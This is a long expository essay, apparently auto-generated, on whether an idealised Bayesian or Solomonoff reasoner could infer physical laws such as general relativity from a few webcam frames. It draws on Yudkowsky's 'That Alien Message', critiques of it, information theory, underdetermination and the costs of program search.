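# Can an ideal Bayesian reasoner infer hidden physical facts from ordinary video alone?

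## What exactly is being claimed?

In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published *That Alien Message*, which is half short story and half essay. In it he wrote that a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam" would come up with general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He claimed only that the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked behind Newtonian mechanics. He added that one frame might be enough if it showed the statics of a bent blade of grass. Readers were still disputing the claim fifteen years later.

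General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, explains falling and orbiting by the curvature of space and time. In the older Newtonian mechanics, masses pull on one another with a force. A Bayesian reasoner assigns each hypothesis a probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Yudkowsky's superintelligence is such a reasoner, with abilities far beyond any human's. The apple example raises the wider question of how many hidden physical facts an ideal reasoner could work out from passive video, meaning footage whose viewer chooses neither what happens in the scene nor where the camera points.

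### The message in the stars

Yudkowsky supports his claim with a story. In a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, the stars begin to flicker. Once a second, a single star grows brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, and the sequence of changes forms a string of bits, with no key for decoding it.

Structure appears almost at once. The first 32 bits and the next 32 differ in only 7 places. Two runs of 32 coin tosses would differ in about 16 places on average, and in 7 or fewer only about once in 950 tries. The bits fall into groups of 32, each with four subgroups of eight. After 16,384 bits the message starts to repeat approximately, as a picture does when one row of pixels ends and a similar row begins. The flickering stops after a month and a half, at 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high with 32 bits per cell.

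The picture is odd because neighbouring cells resemble each other more along the rows than down the columns. After years of work, two explanations remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one sort and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed local rule. The civilisation occasionally shows gifted students only the first 32 rows and checks how well their models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit what everybody has already seen.

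Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits make clear that it fits small motions in the 3+2 dimensional space and looks nothing like what the leading automata would produce. Physicists write equations for the moving objects, but have to make major revisions when the third grid arrives after another ten years. The third grid is the first to provide information about acceleration, since two snapshots show a displacement and it takes a third to show whether the motion is speeding up. This is presumably also why the apple example has three frames. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

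From this Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell absurdly short of using his observations efficiently. He adds that the mathematics can come before the data, as Riemann's curved geometries came before Einstein had a use for them. He also argues that the true limits on inference are loose. One more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are not correlated at all. His standard here is Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with more prior weight given to those with shorter programs. The civilisation in the story comes nowhere near that standard.

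The story is weak evidence, because its author decided that the right theory would be among the guesses and that the alien physics would be learnable. It does show that the feat is not logically absurd, which is perhaps all he needed it to show.

### What a video contains

A webcam produces the same general kind of data. A digital video is a sequence of still images, called frames, and each frame is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light recorded. The frame rate is the number of frames per second, often 30. At 640 by 480 pixels and eight bits per number, one uncompressed frame takes about 7.4 million bits, so a single webcam image contains more data than the grid that Yudkowsky's civilisation spent ten years studying.

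Nothing labels those numbers as light. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, makes this point in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a long reply to the apple sentence. A machine with no prior experience of colour would have only the values, with no concept of "red". titotal assumes for the sake of argument that the machine could work out the image format, but notes that this is by no means guaranteed.

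A video also contains less information than its file size suggests. titotal notes that a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on holds barely more information than one from a Game Boy camera. Ordinary footage has the same problem to a lesser degree, because neighbouring pixels are similar and successive frames are even more so.

### Odds and bits

Bayes' theorem is the rule by which the reasoner learns, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some data D:

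P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, after the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before the data. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, works through an example in which Andrew and Betty have promised a visitor that one of them will be at the airport. The visitor has no idea which, so the prior odds are 1:1. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive the blue car. Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk, and twice as likely to be there already when the visitor comes out. The visitor finds a blue car waiting, and it honks. The odds for Betty against Andrew are then (1:1) × (1:2) × (4:1) × (2:1) = 4:1, so there is an 80% chance that the driver is Betty.

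One bit of evidence changes the odds by a factor of two, so multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding bits. The blue car counts −1 bit for Betty, the honk +2 and the early arrival +1, for a total of +2 bits, or 4:1 again. The bits can be added only because the three clues are independent given who is driving. A second honk a moment later would add almost no evidence, and much of a video is redundant in the same way. titotal asks what frame 2001 of a falling apple could reveal that the first 2000 had not.

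Bits here measure how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over others, not how much storage it takes up. Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* describes a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losers. Each beep provides two bits of evidence. If a ticket makes fourteen independent boxes beep, that gives 28 bits, which brings the odds that it is the winner to only about 2:1. The evidence needed grows slowly with the number of alternatives, and 28 bits is tiny compared with the millions in a webcam frame. But a frame may hold no evidence on a given question if every hypothesis being considered makes its pixels equally probable.

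### Three readings of one sentence

On the weakest reading, Yudkowsky's sentence requires only that general relativity be one of the hypotheses the reasoner has written down. titotal sets this reading aside because a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing anything. Another problem is that a reasoner that lists every computable hypothesis has general relativity on its list before the webcam is switched on, so it would meet this requirement without seeing the apple.

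A much stronger claim would be that the theory holds a substantial share of the posterior probability. titotal argues against something close to this. On titotal's interpretation, three frames of the apple should give Newtonian gravity a high probability, and one frame of the apple plus one of grass should give general relativity a decently high one. titotal bases this interpretation on the wording, arguing that talk of a "dominant hypothesis" and of hypotheses under consideration suggests deduction rather than idle invention.

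The claim could instead be that the frames support general relativity, meaning that they are more probable under it than under its rivals, so seeing them raises its odds. A hypothesis can easily be well supported in this sense and still be very improbable. In Arbital's illustration, a hypothesis starts at −30 bits, receives +5 bits of evidence and ends at −25. A theory can also keep a large share of the probability entirely because of its prior, while the data contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) makes the same distinction between total evidence, which determines how confident one should be, and incremental evidence, which is the change that a new item of data makes.

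Yudkowsky's wording fits the candidate reading best. He says the machine would invent the theory "as a hypothesis", and he concedes that Newton's may be ahead. He gives no probability and does not say that the video of the apple is evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. Still, "direct consideration" by the third frame has to mean more than a place on an endless list, and the phrase suggests a short list of candidates.

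By Yudkowsky's own account, even putting a hypothesis on a shortlist takes a lot of evidence. His earlier essay *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that picking the right answer out of a hundred million candidates takes at least 27 bits of evidence, whether the choice is a hunch or a considered judgement. On this view, Einstein could not have thought of the correct equations without already having most of the evidence needed to be sure of them. The same reasoning moves the modest reading of the webcam claim toward the bold one, because a mind that singled out general relativity after watching an apple would already have most of the evidence it needed to believe the theory.

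A longer shortlist avoids this problem. Cutting a hundred million candidates to a thousand takes about 17 bits, compared with 27 to single out one. A mind that could consider a billion hypotheses at once would have room for nearly all those under thirty bits long, without any evidence. The strength of Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on how short the list is, and he doesn't give a length. This seems to be why the two sides so often argue about different claims.

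Sympathetic readers have tended to settle for a weaker claim. In the discussion of *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (2009), a follow-up post, the claim is that the reasoner could come up with general relativity and notice that it is consistent with the apple's motion. That consistency is weak evidence, since a great many theories share it. A wiki summary quoted in the 2012 rerun of *That Alien Message* makes a still weaker claim, that the reasoner could infer principles "on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames. Even that is too few frames if the reasoner has only positions to work from, because two positions don't determine an acceleration.

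### Who is watching?

The answer also depends heavily on what the reasoner assumes at the start. A reasoner with only a preference for simple hypotheses would have to infer the concepts of a camera, light and a third dimension from the pixel values.

The people in the story are nothing like that. Commenters under *That Alien Message* noticed early that the civilisation has its own planet, a wealth of other sensory experience and thousands of years of science, and that it reads the grids by adapting a physics it already has. Yudkowsky partly answers this in the text. He writes that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat grid would still think of the idea, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces anyway. That seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't explain how such minds would know which parts of mathematics tend to describe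 nature.

A reasoner that already knows physics can use that knowledge when it meets a new scene. Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed*, published just before the story, describes how much someone can infer from such knowledge. In his account, Einstein hardly used the motions of the planets to find general relativity, and instead studied the known laws, identified their common character and inferred what a further law of that character would look like. This is induction from data, but the data were several centuries of accumulated physics. Einstein's success is therefore a good precedent for a machine that knows Maxwell's equations, but a poor one if the machine has only three frames of video.

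The last case is a reasoner that has watched all public video, including lectures and blackboards. It can learn from testimony, which can be strong evidence. Mark Xu, in a short essay on the subject, estimates that when he tells someone his name, the listener's odds that this is his name go from about one in a million to perhaps 20:1 in favour, so two spoken words provide roughly 24 bits of evidence. Similarly, the reasoner can learn Einstein's field equations from a lecturer who writes them on a blackboard, without having to infer them from footage of falling objects. It must first have learned the language, and learned that people at blackboards are usually right about such things, but the same archive has ample material for both.

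It is unclear which of these reasoners Yudkowsky had in mind. His appeal to Solomonoff induction suggests the one that starts from nothing, but the people in his story already know physics. It would be astonishing for a machine with only three frames and a preference for simple hypotheses to be considering general relativity, but unremarkable for one that had the lecture archive.

### What there is to find out

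The apple sentence is about a law, but a video can also leave other kinds of fact open. One is a property of an object, such as the apple's mass. Another is an event the camera missed, such as a hand releasing the apple just above the frame. A third is a constant, which is a number inside a law, such as the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. The law itself is the form of the relation, for example that the acceleration stays the same throughout the fall, or that attraction weakens with the square of the distance. A reasoner can know the form of a law without knowing its constants. Speed in a video is measured in pixels per frame, and converting this to metres per second requires a calibration, a fact from outside the video such as the width of the apple.

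For each of these, one can ask whether the quantity is identifiable, meaning that perfect and unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. If it is not, at least two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, meaning they give every possible recording of that kind the same probability. In titotal's example, apples may fall because the Earth attracts them or because the camera is in a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate. If the pull is uniform, no recording of apples in a closed cabin can distinguish the two, however long the recording or clever the viewer, because the likelihood ratio is 1 for every frame. A view through a window would distinguish them, so identifiability depends on the kind of data as well as the quantity.

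In practice, a solution must be stable as well as unique. *What can be estimated?* (2019), a paper on statistics and causal inference, calls a quantity "estimable" only if a solution exists, is unique and is stable. It borrows these conditions from the theory of inverse problems, which involve reasoning from effects back to causes. Identifiability covers uniqueness. Without stability, a tiny error in the data can produce a huge error in the answer, so a fact may be identifiable from perfect pixels but impossible to infer reliably from real ones.

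A reasoner limited to passive video can observe but cannot intervene. Intervening means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, rather than taking whatever value the world supplies. One commenter under Yudkowsky's story insisted that to learn what dropping does, you have to drop a rock and compare it with a rock you did not drop. titotal's example is Henry Cavendish, who measured the pull between two bodies with a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure against draughts, an arrangement that does not come about by accident. The video might show someone repeating Cavendish's measurement. The reasoner would then see the results of an intervention without having made one, provided it could tell that the person was experimenting.

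## What could a reasoner with unlimited computing power learn from a stream of pixels?

The usual model of a reasoner with unlimited computing power is Solomonoff induction, the standard by which Yudkowsky judged his fictional civilisation. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s as a general method for continuing a sequence. Given a string of 0s and 1s, it assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Video fits this format because its pixel values form such a string when written one after another in binary.

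### Weighing every program

The reasoner starts with a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding this machine coin tosses in place of a written program. Any particular program of n bits then turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a given 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a given 20-bit one. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, defines the probability of a string x as the chance that the machine, fed in this way, prints something that begins with x:

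M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

To prevent double counting, the sum leaves out any program that would still print x with its last bit removed.

The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 on the end. Suppose only three programs fit the bits so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. If the shortest prints a 0 next and the other two print a 1, the reasoner gives the 0 a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If a 1 appears, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the other two stay at 2:1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in which each program gives each bit a likelihood of 0 or 1.

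There are two complications. The first is that some programs print part of the string and then run forever without printing any more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to slightly less than one, and Solomonoff rescales them. The second is that a program can use further coin tosses as a source of noise, so a hypothesis can include random speckle from the camera's sensor.

A reasoner that learns every computable pattern cannot be a computer program, however long it has to run, so "unlimited computing power" has to mean more here than a very fast computer. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor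 never learns it.

### A fixed budget of errors

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the errors of this reasoner have a finite expected total. Let μ be the true process behind the video, a computable rule that gives a probability for each bit in light of the bits before it. K(μ) is the description length of that rule. At each step, the reasoner's probability for a 1 differs from μ's by some amount. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the bound for binary data:

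expected sum of (M's probability − μ's probability)² ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

The sum covers every bit of an endless recording, and some versions add a constant that depends on the machine.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture includes the true process μ, with a weight of about 2 to the power −K(μ). The surprise of a bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave it. Because of that weight, the reasoner's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor that knew μ from the start by at most about K(μ) bits. An error of size e in a probability adds at least 2e²/ln 2 bits of surprise on average, so dividing K(μ) by 2/ln 2 gives the bound.

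If the true process takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 3,466. Three 640 by 480 webcam frames contain 22,118,400 bits, so the average squared error over those frames is at most 0.00016 per bit, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.3 percentage points. Within a tenth of a second of footage, a reasoner that began with no knowledge would, on average, be predicting almost as well as one that knew the true process.

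A real scene needs a much longer description, since the program has to specify the apple, the lighting, the background and the camera. If that takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the bound on total squared error rises to about 2.77 million. A predictor that gave every bit a probability of one half would accumulate at most 1.84 million over one frame, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the first frame. Over three frames, it allows a typical error of 35 percentage points. Guaranteeing a typical error of one percentage point takes about two minutes of footage at 30 frames a second.

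The reasoner may do far better than this. Sterkenburg shows that its total surprise exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture, including the simpler ones, by at most a constant that depends on that predictor's weight. A short program that assumes neighbouring pixels are similar would predict much of the first frame. But this success would come from the smoothness of images and need not involve any mechanics.

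Treating the details of the scene as random would shorten the description. But the true process would then give only probabilities for the pixels, and the reasoner would learn only to match those probabilities.

The theorem limits the total error but not where the errors fall, so even the favourable case of 10,000 bits guarantees less than it seems to. A total of 3,466 allows complete ignorance of about 13,900 bits, at a squared error of 0.25 each. The outline of an apple 100 pixels across, which holds most of the evidence about the fall, takes up roughly 314 pixels, or 7,500 bits, in each frame. The reasoner could therefore predict nearly everything else in the clip perfectly and still do no better than chance on the apple's outline in almost two of the three frames.

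The guarantee weakens further if only part of the recording follows a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which a computable pattern fixes some bits and the others can be anything. The errors on the fixed bits still shrink to zero, but for some patterns their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. All these results assume computable patterns or processes, and Sterkenburg notes that it is hard to evaluate whether nature is computable.

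### Why millions of bits can settle so little

A video frame contains far more bits than a physical theory needs. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates that a program simulating the Standard Model of particle physics and gravity would take about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and perhaps only a tenth of that in its shortest form. By the larger figure, one webcam frame holds 46 times as many bits as the program. Hutter calls these numbers a rule-of-thumb guess, but even a large error would leave the frame with more bits than the program.

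The comparison is misleading, because it counts all the bits in the frame, whatever they are about. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the video V and the hidden fact F:

I(F; V) = H(F) − H(F | V)

H(F) is the reasoner's uncertainty about the fact before seeing the video, in bits, and H(F | V) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be real or a hollow wax copy that looks and moves the same in the footage. The uncertainty is one bit both before and after the video, so the mutual information is zero. A sharper camera would help only if it picked up a difference between the two.

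The mutual information between a pixel bit and a hidden fact is rarely exactly zero or one bit. A pixel bit that agrees with the fact 51% of the time and is otherwise random carries about 0.0003 bits of information about it, so settling a yes-or-no question would take at least about 3,400 such pixels. If the pixels share the same error, even a million may not be enough.

No analysis can increase the information a video contains about a physical fact. By the data-processing inequality, if an analysis A depends on the fact F only through the video V, then I(F; A) ≤ I(F; V). This applies to enlarging the image, reconstructing the scene in three dimensions and anything a superintelligence might do with the file. The inequality also applies to the camera, so the pixels cannot contain more information about the fact than the light that entered the lens. A program that turns a blurred number plate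 into crisp digits draws on other plates in its training data. These may improve its guess, but the extra information comes from outside the video.

Computation matters because a video can contain information that is very hard to extract. A reasoner with unlimited computing power can extract all of it, so the mutual information between the video and a hidden fact is exactly how much the reasoner learns about that fact on average.

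Yudkowsky accepts limits of this kind in *That Alien Message*. He says that each further bit can eliminate at most half of the probability on average. Suppose the reasoner gives a one in eight chance that the next bit is a 1. A 1 would eliminate seven eighths of the probability, but a 0 is seven times as likely and would eliminate only one eighth, so the average is about 22%. Most of the raw bits in a frame fall short of the one-half cap because they are redundant, a limit he also acknowledges.

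He still holds that a reasoner cannot learn quantities that have no correlation with the data "across the probable worlds you imagine". He pictures a reasoner that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those in which some process makes the stars flicker in the observed order. For a webcam, it would look for universes that contain a camera recording exactly these pixels. The reasoner learns any feature that most of the surviving universes share, even if no light from it reached the lens. For example, it could be fairly confident that the far side of the apple is also red, because programs that give the two sides different colors tend to be longer. But the correlation comes partly from the prior, so a reasoner with a different prior might learn something else from the same frame.

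### Hypotheses that no recording can separate

The convergence theorem covers only the prediction of pixels, not knowledge of what lies behind them. Suppose two hypotheses, one 100 bits long and the other 110, predict exactly the same frames. The prior odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter one, and no amount of video will change them. If the longer hypothesis is true, the reasoner will always consider the false one 1,024 times as probable, even while predicting every frame as well as anyone could. One such case is titotal's apple in a closed cabin, which may be near a planet or in an accelerating spaceship.

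The mistake does not count as an error under the theorem, because the process μ specifies only the probabilities of pixels, and both hypotheses give the same probabilities.

The reasoner also doesn't need to choose a hypothesis to predict well. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin that lands heads either one third of the time, with probability 2/3, or two thirds of the time, with probability 1/3. The more likely hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average of the two, 4/9. More tosses would show which coin it is. Observationally equivalent hypotheses agree on every prediction, so the reasoner never has to settle on one of them.

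In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem about the merging of opinions. If a reasoner's prior gives some probability to every event that is possible under the true process, its forecasts almost certainly converge on the true ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for Solomonoff induction this convergence extends to forecasts of the entire infinite future. Two reasoners with very different priors will therefore end up agreeing about what the camera will record. But if one favours the planet by 1,024 to 1 and the other favours the spaceship by the same margin, they will never move any closer on that question, because merging covers only what the camera can record.

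Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two forms. The form just described is contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports rival theories. The holist form comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that no hypothesis can be tested alone. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the law, the account of the instrument or some other assumption. If an apple in a video appears to swerve, the reasoner can revise its theory of mechanics or suppose that the lens distorts the edge of the picture.

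Astronomy shows how hard it can be to choose between a hidden object and a new law. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit. A Solomonoff reasoner would compare description lengths in both cases, weighing the extra bits needed for a hidden planet against those needed for a new law. This procedure is clear, but it gives the right answer only if the simpler account happens to be true or if further data come in.

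W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. He held that beliefs form a web that touches experience only at its edges, and that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is easier to apply to a webcam. He recommends believing only a theory's observable consequences, according to Kyle Stanford's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023). A reasoner that followed this advice would have nothing left to learn once its predictions were perfect. It also couldn't say what was under the apple's skin unless somebody cut the apple open.

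The usual reply to underdetermination is that theories can fit the same evidence without being equally good. Quine thought that people revise their beliefs in favour of simplicity, familiarity, scope and fruitfulness, though he regarded these virtues as pragmatic. Carrier argues in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that scientists choose between empirically equivalent accounts on non-empirical grounds, and that these choices reveal their values. Solomonoff induction quantifies one of these virtues, simplicity.

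Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes rival theories that fit the data collected so far from those that share every observable consequence. A rival of the first kind can always be constructed, but Worrall sees no reason to regard it as equally well supported. For example, a theory on which apples fall normally until frame 300 and then rise fits the first 299 frames, but it needs extra bits to describe the exception and fails at frame 300. No later frame can distinguish a rival of the second kind from the original theory.

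Simplicity helps less in choosing between observationally equivalent theories. Hutter defends the preference for short theories because they are more likely to predict correctly, but this reason applies only when the theories' predictions differ, and observationally equivalent theories predict exactly the same recordings. The odds of 1,024 to 1 then come entirely from the reasoner's prior, a starting preference that no amount of video can test. The preference may still be sensible, and most people would reject a needlessly complicated account of an apple without waiting for a test.

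### The choice of programming language

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" universal machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the second string is simpler. Someone could design a language in which "falls for three frames and then rises" is shorter than "keeps falling". *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that the relative probabilities of any finite set of hypotheses depend entirely on the description language, and that this choice can outweigh any finite amount of data.

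Defenders reply that switching between any two given languages lengthens a description by at most the length of an interpreter, which lets a program in one language run in the other. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, switching adds at most 347 to the bound on total squared error, which is negligible beside the 22 million bits in three frames. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

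This reply works well for predicting pixels. It fails for hypotheses that predict the same observations, because a 1,000-bit interpreter could turn a ten-bit lead into a ten-bit deficit, and no later frame will correct it. The reply is also weak for a short clip. Even a clip with millions of bits is a very small sample for inferring the law of gravity if only fifty of those bits bear on it.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges that the choice of language matters when there is little data, and recommends supplying prior knowledge before the data. A reasoner that has already processed a library will depend much less on its original language. Solomonoff was also happy to build knowledge into the machine by giving short codes to concepts the researcher expects to need. Both remedies are reasonable, but a reasoner given this knowledge has not learned everything from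 three frames.

Averaging over all languages doesn't avoid an arbitrary choice, because the weights in the average must also be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that a prior over all universal machines leads back to the same class of priors. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* raises an additional problem for practical versions. The assurance that different languages eventually lead to the same predictions applies to the exact method, which no computer can carry out, and two computable approximations need not converge in this way.

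In practice, nobody proposes to use a gruesome language, and the disagreements among ordinary ones are probably modest. But the theory gives no reason to avoid gruesome languages. Sterkenburg argues that defending a particular machine looks suspiciously like defending a particular set of assumptions about the world, which seems correct. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity matters much in the convergence proofs, which need only a prior that gives every hypothesis in the class some weight.

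### The cost of connecting laws to pixels

Laws of physics describe particles and fields, but a webcam file contains numbers from 0 to 255. To predict the file, a hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which specify where the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into numbers. The prior penalises the combined length of the laws and the bridge rules. A hypothesis with the wrong laws can therefore beat one with the right laws if its bridge rules are short enough.

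*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a 2013 essay, illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary program called Cai. Cai receives a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow signals and models its world as a grid of nine tiles, each black, white or grey. On one hypothesis, each colour always corresponds to one shade of tile, but the laws by which the tiles change have many exceptions. On another, the tiles follow a single law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but grey tiles to the north register as black. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has received so far, but they imply different states of the world and predict different signals next.

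According to the essay, limits on the complexity of bridge rules can be too loose or too strict. With no limit, a reasoner could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each atom to some part of the reasoner's experience. If the rules must be very simple, the reasoner will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences. For a webcam, that would be a flat grid of coloured cells, much like the cellular automaton that the scientists in Yudkowsky's story considered.

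Hutter argues that it takes few bits to locate the observer. His method adds the length of the program for the universe to the length of a program that extracts the observations, and he uses a video camera as an example of an observer. It takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, far less than the length of even the shortest version of his physics program.

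That figure covers only the location. Hutter says a complete theory must also specify random noise and the observer's powers of perception, but he leaves both out of this calculation. A real webcam has a lens, colour filters and usually a compression scheme, all of which take bits to describe. The 111 bits are also enough only if the program has already generated this particular universe, with its stars in a definite order. If chance played a part in producing the Earth and its apples, the hypothesis must either specify those outcomes, which makes its description longer, or give the data a lower probability.

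With enough footage, a longer but more accurate theory can overtake a shorter one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right laws and their bridge rules take 1,016,000 bits together, while a flat world of coloured patches takes 600,000. The flat world starts 416,000 bits ahead. If its cruder predictions add 100 extra bits of surprise per frame, its lead shrinks by only 300 bits in three frames but disappears after 4,160 frames, or about two minutes and twenty seconds. Hutter compares the Earth-centred and Sun-centred models in a similar way. The Sun-centred model needs a change of coordinates to explain what astronomers see from the Earth, and it is preferred if it saves more bits elsewhere than this change adds.

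If two rival theories need the same bridge rules, those rules lower the prior probability of both by the same factor, which cancels out of the odds between them. Newton's theory and Einstein's both need a description of a camera, an apple and a planet below the frame. These descriptions could rank both theories far below some theory of a flat world of moving patches, but they give neither an advantage over the other.

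## Can a reasoner with limited computing power find the right explanation?

Solomonoff induction puts no limit on computing time, but any real machine has only so much. Such a machine would fail almost immediately if it imitated the ideal in the obvious way, by running every program in order of length, shortest first, and keeping those that reproduce the video.

### Trying every program

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a search through all programs doubles in size with every extra bit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, or about 2³⁹⁹, since it began. Even if testing a program took a single operation, a computer made of everything in the observable universe would by now have tested only programs of up to about 398 bits, or 50 bytes, which is less than a line of ordinary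 text.

The programs that might explain a video are longer. During a 2022 argument about Yudkowsky's story, a commenter on LessWrong, the web forum he founded, pointed to a ray tracer that seemed to fit into 64 bytes, or 512 bits. A ray tracer is a program that draws a three-dimensional scene by following rays of light. There are 2⁵¹² strings of that length, about 10³⁴ times Lloyd's total number of operations. The ray tracer alone also doesn't specify what is in the scene. Hutter's lower guess for the laws of physics was around 16,000 bits.

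The reasoner must also run the programs. Some never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The right program may also be far too slow. Lloyd treats the same 10¹²⁰ as a lower bound on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. A reasoner that guessed the true laws and ran them from the beginning would therefore use all the available operations on one hypothesis. Yudkowsky's idea of simulating every simple universe makes sense only with unlimited computing power.

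A limited reasoner needs a rougher description of the world, and the best rough description may look nothing like the underlying laws. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with only a few rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules. An observer with less does better to learn the recurring shapes, some of which travel across the grid, and what happens when they meet. Its model can be longer than the rules that produced the data. Similarly, a limited reasoner watching an apple would find the idea of a solid round object useful long before the idea of atoms.

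### Searching without a full list

Recognizing partly correct guesses accounts for much of the work saved in real searches. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion settings. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a burglar needs at most 100 tries, because each dial can be solved separately in at most ten. An uncompressed video file gives similar feedback. A reasoner that guesses the right number of pixels per row will find that neighbouring rows match, even if it doesn't yet know what the numbers in the file represent.

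*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a search that works this way. Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote candidate functions, which were scored by how closely they reproduced the example grids. The best candidates became the starting point for the next generation, and the two best overall supplied the final answers. Such a search can get stuck on a wrong program that scores well. The score also gives no guidance when a nearly right program produces output that looks no better than noise.

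Reusable parts shorten the search in another way. If a program needs 30 steps, each chosen from 16 basic instructions, there are 16³⁰, or 2¹²⁰, possibilities. If the reasoner has a library of 1,024 routines from earlier problems, and a sequence of five of them does the same job, there are only 2⁵⁰ sequences to search. At a billion tests a second, the first search would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years and the second about 13 days. One existing system builds up this sort of knowledge from number sequences. It starts with random programs, checks them against a large catalogue of sequences, keeps the smallest and fastest that match, and trains a neural network on them to propose the next batch.

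Known mathematics is a library of the same kind. In the LessWrong argument, a defender of Yudkowsky's view extended his point about vector spaces to ray tracers, which require geometry and linear algebra but no physics. The defender expected a patient mathematician to think of them within the first million guesses. A critic replied that humans invented ray tracers only after learning physics, from far more evidence than one picture. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but the critic's matters more for the apple, because the computation and data used to build the library count toward what the reasoner needs.

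Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin devised in the early 1970s, runs all programs side by side, so one that never stops cannot block the others. A program of l bits gets about 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, which is roughly one step in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. If some program of l bits produces a correct answer in t steps, including the time to check it, the search finds a correct answer within about 2ˡ × t steps. Adding one bit to the program's length therefore raises this limit as much as doubling its running time.

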